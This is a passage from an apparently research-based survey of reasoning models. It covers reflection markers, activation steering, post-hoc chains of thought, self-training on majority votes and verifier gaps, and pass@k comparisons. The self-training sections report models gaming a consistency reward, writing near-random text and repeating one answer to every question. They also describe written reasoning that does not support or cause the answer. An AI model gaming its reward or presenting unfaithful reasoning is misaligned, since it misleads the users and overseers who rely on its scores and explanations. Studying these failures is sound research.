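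Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on Qwen3-8B's solutions. Training on the most reflective solutions made final answers 4.05 points more accurate than training on the least reflective. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response. Kang and colleagues suggest that models learn several ways to approach the same problem from reflective solutions. Adding more examples in which reflection corrected a mistake made no difference. After a wrong answer, the models' next answer was right about 4% to 6% of the time, whether all of the training examples contained a correction or none did.

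Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after this training, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3. SCoRe's bonus for progress was designed to counter this tendency.

### Changes of course before an answer

Kang and colleagues' method misses corrections that a model makes before its first answer. If a model writes "wait" and notices a slip in its algebra before reaching that answer, the method counts the correction as part of the first answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes two uses of "wait". The word tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning before the answer suddenly becomes likely, and usually introduces a double-check or a summary afterwards. The finding that reflection rarely changes an answer applies mainly to the later use.

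d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and collected more than a million responses at different stages of training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of the way. GPT-4o judged whether each response had abandoned one strategy for another. Such shifts appeared in 6.31% of responses and did not become more helpful as training went on.

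For the 1.5B model, which wrote most of the responses, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without a shift.

On mathematics problems, accuracy was 14.4% when the model changed strategy during a response and 32.7% when it didn't. But a model is more likely both to change strategy and to fail on problems it finds hard. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared responses to the same problem, the gap fell from 18.4 points to 8.3. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because the model may do so mainly in attempts that have already gone wrong. On crosswords, responses with a change of strategy were more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant when responses to the same problem were compared.

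They also tested DeepSeek-R1, whose responses were less accurate when they contained a shift. But R1 solved only about 54% of MATH-500 problems even when its responses contained no shift, while the best reasoning models solve more than 95%, so something in the set-up probably lowered its accuracy.

To test whether a model reconsiders more often when it is uncertain, and gains more by doing so, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured the entropy of its choice at each token,

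Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v),

where pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at step t. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. They averaged it over each response and compared the most uncertain 20% with the rest. In mathematics, shifts were actually less common in uncertain responses, though in crosswords they were more common. Mathematics responses with a shift were 22.9 points less accurate among the more confident 80%, and 7.4 points less accurate among the uncertain 20%. The smaller gap was not significant after adjustment. Uncertainty therefore removed much of the apparent harm but did not reveal a benefit.

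Prompting the model to reconsider, by contrast, improved its accuracy. The researchers ran the model again on every problem and added a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains on uncertain responses. Every question received the cue, so this test avoids the problem of shifts occurring more often on hard questions.

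The model still showed little ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the first pass had produced about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At those rates, the second pass would stop helping once the model solved about half the problems on the first. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did not compare the second pass with a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

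These were small models, and size seems to matter. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) found that small models often write reflective words, but that these words have a substantially stronger causal effect on success in larger models.

### Puzzles that require a new interpretation

Mathematics may also be a poor place to look for changes of mind. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) used rebus puzzles, which encode a phrase in pictures, the placement of characters and words that sound alike. They counted an aha moment only if something prompted the model to substantially revise its answer or interpretation and the model cited evidence for the change. They found 0.53 aha moments per rebus puzzle, compared with 0.32 per problem on AIME 2024 and 0.03 on MATH-500.

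All eleven models, most of them from 2026, scored higher on their final answers than on their first answers, by 0.6 to 11.4 points. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones, which clearly passes the first test of deliberate behaviour.

Models also produced better ideas and then dropped them. This happened to 7.7% to 60.2% of the improvements that Guo and colleagues identified, depending on the model. Even when a model pointed out a conflict between its answer and the evidence, it failed to make an effective revision in 33% to 67% of responses.

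To find out whether the earlier reasoning was holding the models back, Guo and colleagues stopped two of them at a point where they had noticed a conflict but their current answer was wrong. The models then continued either with all their earlier reasoning or with only a short statement of the evidence and the conflict:

| Model | Earlier reasoning | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
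|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Kept | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Removed | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Kept | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Removed | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Removing the earlier reasoning made the models much more likely to give up a wrong answer, but they usually replaced it with another wrong one. They also made more errors when the current answer was right. The samples were small, with 60 wrong answers for one model and 44 for the other. Still, Feng and colleagues similarly found that a model finds more mistakes in a finished solution when it isn't given the reasoning behind it.

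Some of the failures had little to do with reflection, since reconsidering an answer doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. When Guo and colleagues added a written description of the picture, accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points in the three models they tested.

### Changing an answer without words

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that does not write out its reasoning. Instead, it passes its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly before answering. The number of passes varied during training, so researchers can read off the answer it would give at any point in the loop.

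Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes and another then led for at least three and became the final choice. This happened in 32% of cases on their 260 multiple-choice questions. In one case, the model was asked what starfish are classified as, and it first favoured "fish" before moving to the correct answer, "echinoderm". The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

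Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking, the opposite of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's result. The 34% is probably a relative difference. About 52% of reversals ended on the right answer, so a relative difference would put accuracy in the other cases at about 39%. A gap of 34 percentage points would put it at about 18%, worse than guessing among four options.

The model also explored for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question, and it never settled when none of the options was correct. This is good evidence that it explored longer when questions were harder. Cui and Ye also conclude that backtracking caused the higher accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker because they did not prevent the model from backtracking and measure the effect. The result comes from one small model, but it shows that a model can reverse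 its answer without writing "wait".

### Taking the words away

If "wait" helps a model to reconsider, blocking the word should lower accuracy. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, set the probability of "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and about 30 other words to zero in two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output:

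| Model | Words | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Allowed | 28.0% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| 1.5B | Blocked | 28.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
| 7B | Allowed | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| 7B | Blocked | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |

With the words blocked, the models continued to check their work using different words. The effect on accuracy was mixed, and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response makes it hard to interpret. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same 7B model used more than 12,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem and solved 42.7%. Blocking the words may therefore have helped partly by letting the model finish within the limit.

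More selective methods target reflection that only repeats what the model has already established. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) noticed that models give "wait" a lower probability when it introduces this kind of repetition. Blocking the word only when its probability was low shortened responses by 8.4% to 18.7% across five models, with almost no change in accuracy.

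Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, changed the model's internal vectors instead of its vocabulary. At selected layers, they replaced each vector h with

h′ = h − (1 − α)(d · h)d,

where d is a direction of length 1 that distinguishes reflective passages from other reasoning. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the whole component along d. On MATH-500, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 21.8% fewer tokens and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy.

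Yuan and colleagues removed redundant checks from solutions, trained models on the shortened solutions, and then used reinforcement learning to reward short, correct answers. The 7B model's responses became 43% shorter, and its average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. The 1.5B model also improved on average, but its score on AIME 2024, one of the hardest tests, fell from 30.8% to 26.7%.

Models can therefore do without much of their reflection, but perhaps not on hard problems. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when they penalized words associated with uncertainty during training. Selective methods may work because they keep the useful reflections.

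### Answers fixed before the reasoning

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measured how much each step of a chain of thought influenced the final answer in eleven models. In Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, more than 30% of the steps on MATH problems had almost no effect. Removing the least influential half of the steps largely preserved accuracy.

One possible reason is that the model has already settled on its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small models that developers had tuned to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. The researchers recorded the model's internal vectors just before it began to reason, and subtracted the average for questions it went on to answer "no" from the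 average for those it answered "yes":

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

They then measured how closely the vector for a new question pointed in the direction of w. On three of the four tasks, this score usually predicted the final answer very well. A question that the model would answer "yes" scored higher than one it would answer "no" more than 90% of the time in all but one combination of model and task.

Adding w to the vectors or subtracting it from them as the model wrote often reversed the model's answer. Equally large changes in unrelated directions did so less often. The reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. In one case, the model first stated that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and then accepted an implausible sentence about him. In other cases, it gave correct reasons and then a conclusion that did not follow from them. However, the researchers kept adding w while the model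 wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from that step.

A model that settles on an answer early can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need the reasoning to reach their answers. But when the researchers replaced it with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on one of the tasks, spotting anachronisms.

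Cox and colleagues also tried the method on one model trained to reason at length. They had some success predicting its answers from the vectors but little success changing those answers, so the results for the smaller models may not apply to such models. The early vectors were also a much poorer guide to the final answer in all five models on logical deduction, a harder task where written reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. On such problems, the answer seems to form while the model is writing, so a "wait" has more chance to change it.

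## How can a model learn from its own judgements, and where does it stop?

R-Zero's solver trained on its own majority answers and gained several points on mathematics tests, although nothing outside the model checked those answers. There is a simple argument that this should be impossible:

1. A model's answers, votes and critiques all come from its weights and the question in the prompt.
2. Filtering or combining that output cannot add information about which answers are right.
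3. Training on it therefore gives the model no information that it lacked.
4. So the training cannot make the model better at answering.

The second premise follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If T is the truth about some questions, W is the model's weights and D is data generated from W alone, then

I(T; D) ≤ I(T; W),

where I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A.

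Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem but reject step 4. The theorem limits how much information the data can hold, but not how much work it takes to use that information. The rules of multiplication determine 17 × 24, yet a person who knows the rules still has to work out that the answer is 408. Memorising the answer adds nothing that the rules didn't already imply, but it makes the person faster and less likely to make a mistake next time. Self-training can work in the same way. Sampling and checking many answers takes computation, and training stores the result in the weights, so a single attempt is more likely to reach it.

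The first premise is also slightly too strong for most experiments, because people usually choose the questions, and that choice carries some information about what is worth practising.

### Sharpening

Let π_base(y | x) be the probability that the base model writes response y to prompt x, and let r_self(y | x) be a score for y that comes from the base model alone, such as a grade or a measure of confidence. Sharpening is any process that moves the model towards its own highest-scoring responses:

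π̂(x) ≈ arg max_y r_self(y | x).

In their theory, Huang and colleagues use the simplest score, log π_base(y | x), so the target is the base model's most probable response. A model may need training to produce this response because always taking the most likely next token can miss it. Suppose a solution begins with "Add" with probability 0.6 and "Multiply" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after "Add" and 0.9 after "Multiply". Taking the most likely token first leads to a response with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the best response that starts with "Multiply" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

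Finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model and prompt. Computing the probability of a given response is easy. A model can therefore sample N responses, keep the most probable one and train on it. Huang and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P_x[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where y*(x) is the base model's most probable response. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the trained model gives that response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

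The definition of sharpening does not require high-scoring responses to be correct, so sharpening improves accuracy only if they tend to be. It makes a model worse where the model's most likely response is a common misconception. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks and found that choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often worked better than taking the most likely token at each step. One model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions to MATH problems than to its wrong ones.

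Sharpening also depends on how often the base model already produces the target response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = E_x[ 1 / π_base(y*(x) | x) ],

and prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with C. A prompt whose best response has probability 0.5 contributes 2 to this average, and one whose best response has probability 0.001 contributes 1,000. If half the prompts are of each kind, C is 501, so the hard prompts account for nearly all of the cost. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this cost.

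### The generation–verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model's judgement could improve its answers. Let J(f) be the expected score of model f's responses, such as the share that are right. A verifier g gives each response a weight w_g, for example 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Reweighting the responses gives a new distribution,

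f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w_g(x, y),

and the generation–verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

In self-training, f and g are the same model in two roles.

Filtering helps only when the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers to a question are right, and its verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so about 82% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% before filtering. The gap is 22 points. If the verifier instead accepts 90% of both kinds, it accepts 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones. The share that are right stays at 60%, and the gap is zero.

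The definition compares answers to the same question because a verifier could produce a training set with few errors without helping the model choose between a right and a wrong answer to any one question. A verifier that accepted every answer to easy questions and rejected every answer to hard ones would do this.

If the acceptance rates in the first example never changed and the model learned perfectly from each filtered set, accuracy would reach 93% after two rounds and 98% after three. However, the verifier has already accepted the wrong answers that survive the first round, and it is likely to accept them again. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size.

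They also found that some of the improvement came from formatting rather than judgement. After one round, fine-tuning had taught the 7B and 14B models to put their answers in the required format, so they scored higher than their starting accuracy and gap could explain.

Small models often had no positive gap on mathematics problems. Among larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with pretraining compute, at least when the verifier reasoned in writing before giving a score. But a model may still struggle to check answers that are easy to check in principle. On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, the gap was close to zero for Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The 72B model solved 8.8% of the puzzles but had a gap of 17 points, so filtering its answers would nearly triple its accuracy.

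### Why facts are different

Filtering barely helped with trivia. Song and colleagues found a gap of under one point on Natural Questions for every Qwen-2 model they tested, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. They suggest that checking adds little because the training data either contained the fact or didn't. A model can use the rules of arithmetic to work out the product of two numbers it doesn't remember, but it has no such rules for the date of an obscure battle.

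Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can recognise facts that they cannot produce. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

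The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether models could judge answers that the researchers supplied, including the correct one, but in self-training the model has to produce the correct answer before it can accept it. Filtering does not help a model that can recognise Hoibalbali as the cure if none of its sampled answers is Hoibalbali.

The gap for facts also depends on how much the model has read about them. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Where coverage was thin, the models could neither produce nor recognise the facts. With more coverage they could recognise them, and with still more they could do both. The opportunity for self-training therefore lies in the middle of this range, where models can recognise facts they cannot yet produce, and it disappears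 with further exposure to the facts.

Models can also fail as verifiers when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. A model in this state cannot filter out the old answer, much like the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones.

### A closed loop compared with known answers

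*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how close a closed loop can come to training with known answers. The main test was Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. Puzzles with more people are harder. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight.

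In the simplest version, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each solution 16 times. A solution is labelled right if the share of favourable verdicts reaches a threshold τ, and wrong if the share of unfavourable ones does. With τ = 0.6, either label requires at least ten matching verdicts, and the program discards solutions with a more even split. Training then raises the probability of the solutions labelled right relative to those labelled wrong. A higher threshold makes the labels more accurate but leaves fewer examples.

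In another version, the model revises its solution after reading its own criticism. The training pairs then consist of a solution that it rejected and the revision that it accepted. The table shows average accuracy after one stage of training, using the best threshold for each model:

| Model | Before | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
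| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The 4B model gained 9.7 points from its own verdicts and 15.6 from known answers, so its own judgement gave it about 60% of the benefit of known answers. With revision, the 12B model did almost as well as it did when trained with known answers. The 1B model barely improved, and at three of the four thresholds it got worse. Qi and colleagues conclude that self-training needs a certain level of ability, but size isn't the only factor, since Qwen2.5-7B gained only about 2 of a possible 13 points. Choosing the best threshold also requires some known answers, so these figures slightly overstate what a model can gain from its own judgements alone.

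The verdicts help explain the difference between the two smaller Gemma models. Qi and colleagues gave each model 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to judge. The 1B model accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless. The 4B model did only a little better, accepting 26 right solutions and 21 wrong ones. One round of training on noisy verdicts improved both its solutions and its verdicts. It then accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, so the share of accepted solutions that were right rose from 55% to 78%.

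Even so, further rounds added little. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 40.7% after one round to 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The third round raised the score at one of four thresholds and lowered it at the other three. Training first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five worked slightly better, reaching 44.8%.

Training with known answers on the easier and then the harder puzzles raised accuracy to 53.3%. Qi and colleagues compare all their closed-loop methods with this figure and report a gap of about 8 to 13 points. That is fair for the two-stage result of 44.8%, but the single-stage results should be compared with 46.6%, which makes their gaps 4 to 6 points.

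After one round of self-training, a single round of training on known answers raised accuracy to 53.2%, compared with 43.3% for a second round of self-training. The model could still learn a good deal from these puzzles, so self-training plateaued because of the quality of the model's own verdicts. Over three rounds of self-training, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right stayed close to 78%, which fits the idea that the training was mainly sharpening.

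The gains were much smaller on other problems. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a broad collection of reasoning questions. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but did not improve on GSM8K. Accuracy on Knights and Knaves rose only from 31.0% to 33.2%, so practice in judging general reasoning barely helped with the puzzles. With 40,000 examples, the scores on the table problems and the puzzles fell slightly.

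Qi and colleagues suspect that the verifier cannot reliably distinguish sound solutions from merely plausible ones when questions are open-ended. They could not test this directly, because many of the questions have no answer a program can check. The model also had less room to improve on MATH-500, where it already solved three-quarters of the problems.

### Rewards from votes

A majority vote can replace the verifier. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the answers. As in R-Zero, an answer earns a reward if it matches the majority answer. TTRL takes the majority over 64 attempts and recomputes it as the model changes.

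Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zuo and colleagues also report that trained models were more accurate with a single attempt than the original model was with a majority vote, so the training did more than save the computation needed for voting. This is possible because the votes can improve during training. On one set of competition problems, the accuracy of single answers and of majority answers rose together.

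However, these models can improve a lot from very little information. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning with known answers to just eight mathematics problems. Eight problems can't teach much mathematics, so the model must have already had, or nearly had, most of that ability. The same is probably true of much of the gain from voting.

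*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways a vote can go wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may favour a less probable one. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote over five attempts picks the wrong answer about 41% of the time, and a vote over 65 attempts does so about 21% of the time. More samples can reduce this sampling error, but when the most probable answer is wrong, they make the vote more certain to pick it.

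The reward also does not depend on the margin of the vote, so an answer that wins by 17 votes to 15 becomes the target just as one that wins by 31 to 1 does. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises voting for discarding this information.

### How a model learns to agree with itself

Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and other answers 25%. The wrong answer wins the vote and earns the reward. If each round of training doubles the wrong answer's odds, its share rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%, while the right answer's share falls to 9%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how checking answers with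 an outside tool can correct a wrong majority answer before training reinforces it.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that training a model on its own majority votes can end in complete collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on others. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before. When trained on two of the collections, it matched the peak accuracy of a copy trained with known answers.

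On the third and hardest collection, of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the copy trained with known answers kept improving. The model's reward jumped as its accuracy collapsed. It had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Longer training on one of the easier collections caused a similar collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in three other Qwen models.

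Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question, much as Pu and colleagues' solver could earn it by repeating one wrong output. Early in training, the easiest way to increase agreement may be to solve more problems correctly, because correct answers tend to match. Later, it may be easier to ignore the question and repeat one answer. Stopping training in time preserves the gains, but Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, which reintroduces an outside check.

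Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards confidence instead of agreement. Its measure, self-certainty, is the average over the response of

KL(U ‖ p_n) = Σ_v (1/V) log[ (1/V) / p_n(v) ],

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, U gives them all equal probability, and p_n(v) is the model's probability for token v at position n. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the measure is 0 when they are equally likely and 0.51 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. A confident response earns more than a hesitant one, even if it is wrong. This reward carries the same risk as a vote, because a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

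### Which models can learn from weak signals?

Rahman and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on Qwen and Llama models, using mathematics, science and graph problems. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics and improved in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. The models failed even though the researchers had used known answers to select problems that each model solved only some of the time.

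Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the known answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when as many as 70% of the answers were wrong. A likely reason is that these target answers stay fixed during training and differ between questions. The model can't increase its reward by giving the same answer to everything, as it can when its own votes set the target.

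Llama models did much worse. Trained on only eight problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct almost reached its maximum training reward in 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Llama improved much less on new problems. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the difference. When another language model judged whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, Llama's often did not, even when the answer was right. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. They also conclude that reasoning faithfulness, their term for whether the written reasoning supports the answer, predicts which models can learn from weak signals.

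They then tried to correct the problem before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the Llama base model on 43,500 mathematics questions, with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. When majority votes provided the reward, the model improved only if it had been trained on full reasoning. Pretraining it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit of full reasoning.

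This is good evidence that preparation matters, but weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause, because the full solutions may also have taught the model new methods and ways of checking its work. Gandhi and colleagues had found that a Llama model improved far more with reinforcement learning after training on examples of checking and backtracking. In both cases, the material that helped came from outside the model.

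Training with known answers has limits too. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. Some puzzles suited one method and some the other. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with known answers on longer puzzles. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60%, while models that had learned both exceeded 95%, mostly by learning which method to use for each puzzle. The models also got better at carrying out the methods, but only when the new puzzles were harder than the earlier ones. The researchers saw no new method appear, even though every reward was correct.

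## Are the gains better reasoning or better-shaped output?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' small Qwen model became much better at arithmetic puzzles without finding a new way to solve them, so a higher score doesn't always mean a new ability. A model's score can rise because it solves problems it couldn't solve before, but also because it now finishes before running out of tokens, puts its answer where the grading program can find it, or solves a problem nine times in ten instead of five.

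For anyone who relies on the answers, a model that gets them right more consistently is reasoning better, even if it could already get them right occasionally. Finishing on time and following a format are also useful, but they can raise a score without changing the reasoning.

Most experiments that separate better reasoning from better-shaped output use models trained on their own attempts with an outside check, usually a known answer. They are only indirect evidence about closed loops, which have no outside check. But a closed loop gives a model less information than known answers do, so it would be surprising if it added abilities that training with known answers did not.

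### What a model can solve in many attempts

Researchers usually look for new ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. (Pass@1 is the ordinary accuracy of a single attempt.) They generate n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. If two of ten attempts are right, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

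Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while the trained version has a 60% chance on half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the trained model leads by 30% to 10%. With seven attempts, the base model leads by 52% to 50%, and with 50 it solves nearly every problem.

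In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to their base models on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

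A model could reach some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model produced at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six.

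Even careful reading can miss errors. One base-model solution printed as correct answers a problem about how many of 900 residents own all four listed items. The model gives one sum as 1,924 when it should be 2,024, and another as 805 when it should be 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. Some of the base models' success at large k may therefore be luck of this kind. But the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

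Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, extended the comparison to tasks that require using tools over several turns. They tested 14 base models and the versions that developers had trained further. The base models needed a harness, here a simple prompt and software that tolerates badly formatted tool calls. The table shows how the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

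| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The trained version was much more consistent, but it failed 44% of the tasks on every attempt, and the base model overtook it after about three attempts. Developers had not fully disclosed how they trained these models, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the loss. Oh et al. also switched off the trained models' long reasoning for the main comparison.

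The base model's wider coverage helps a user only if they can tell which attempt succeeded. Without an outside check, the trained model is usually the better choice. Closed loops may also narrow coverage or leave it unchanged, since Qi and colleagues' self-training barely changed the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts.

### Does longer training reach further?

In the main reply, *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, if prolonged enough, does widen the set of problems a model can solve. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that the trained models produced solutions that were absent from the base model.

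Yue and colleagues had tested the effect of longer training on a smaller scale. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
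| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones. Pass@256 on the new problems fell by 4.4 points. But this experiment doesn't refute the claim, because ProRL v2, a later model from the same project, trained for 3,000 steps on a broader mix of subjects.

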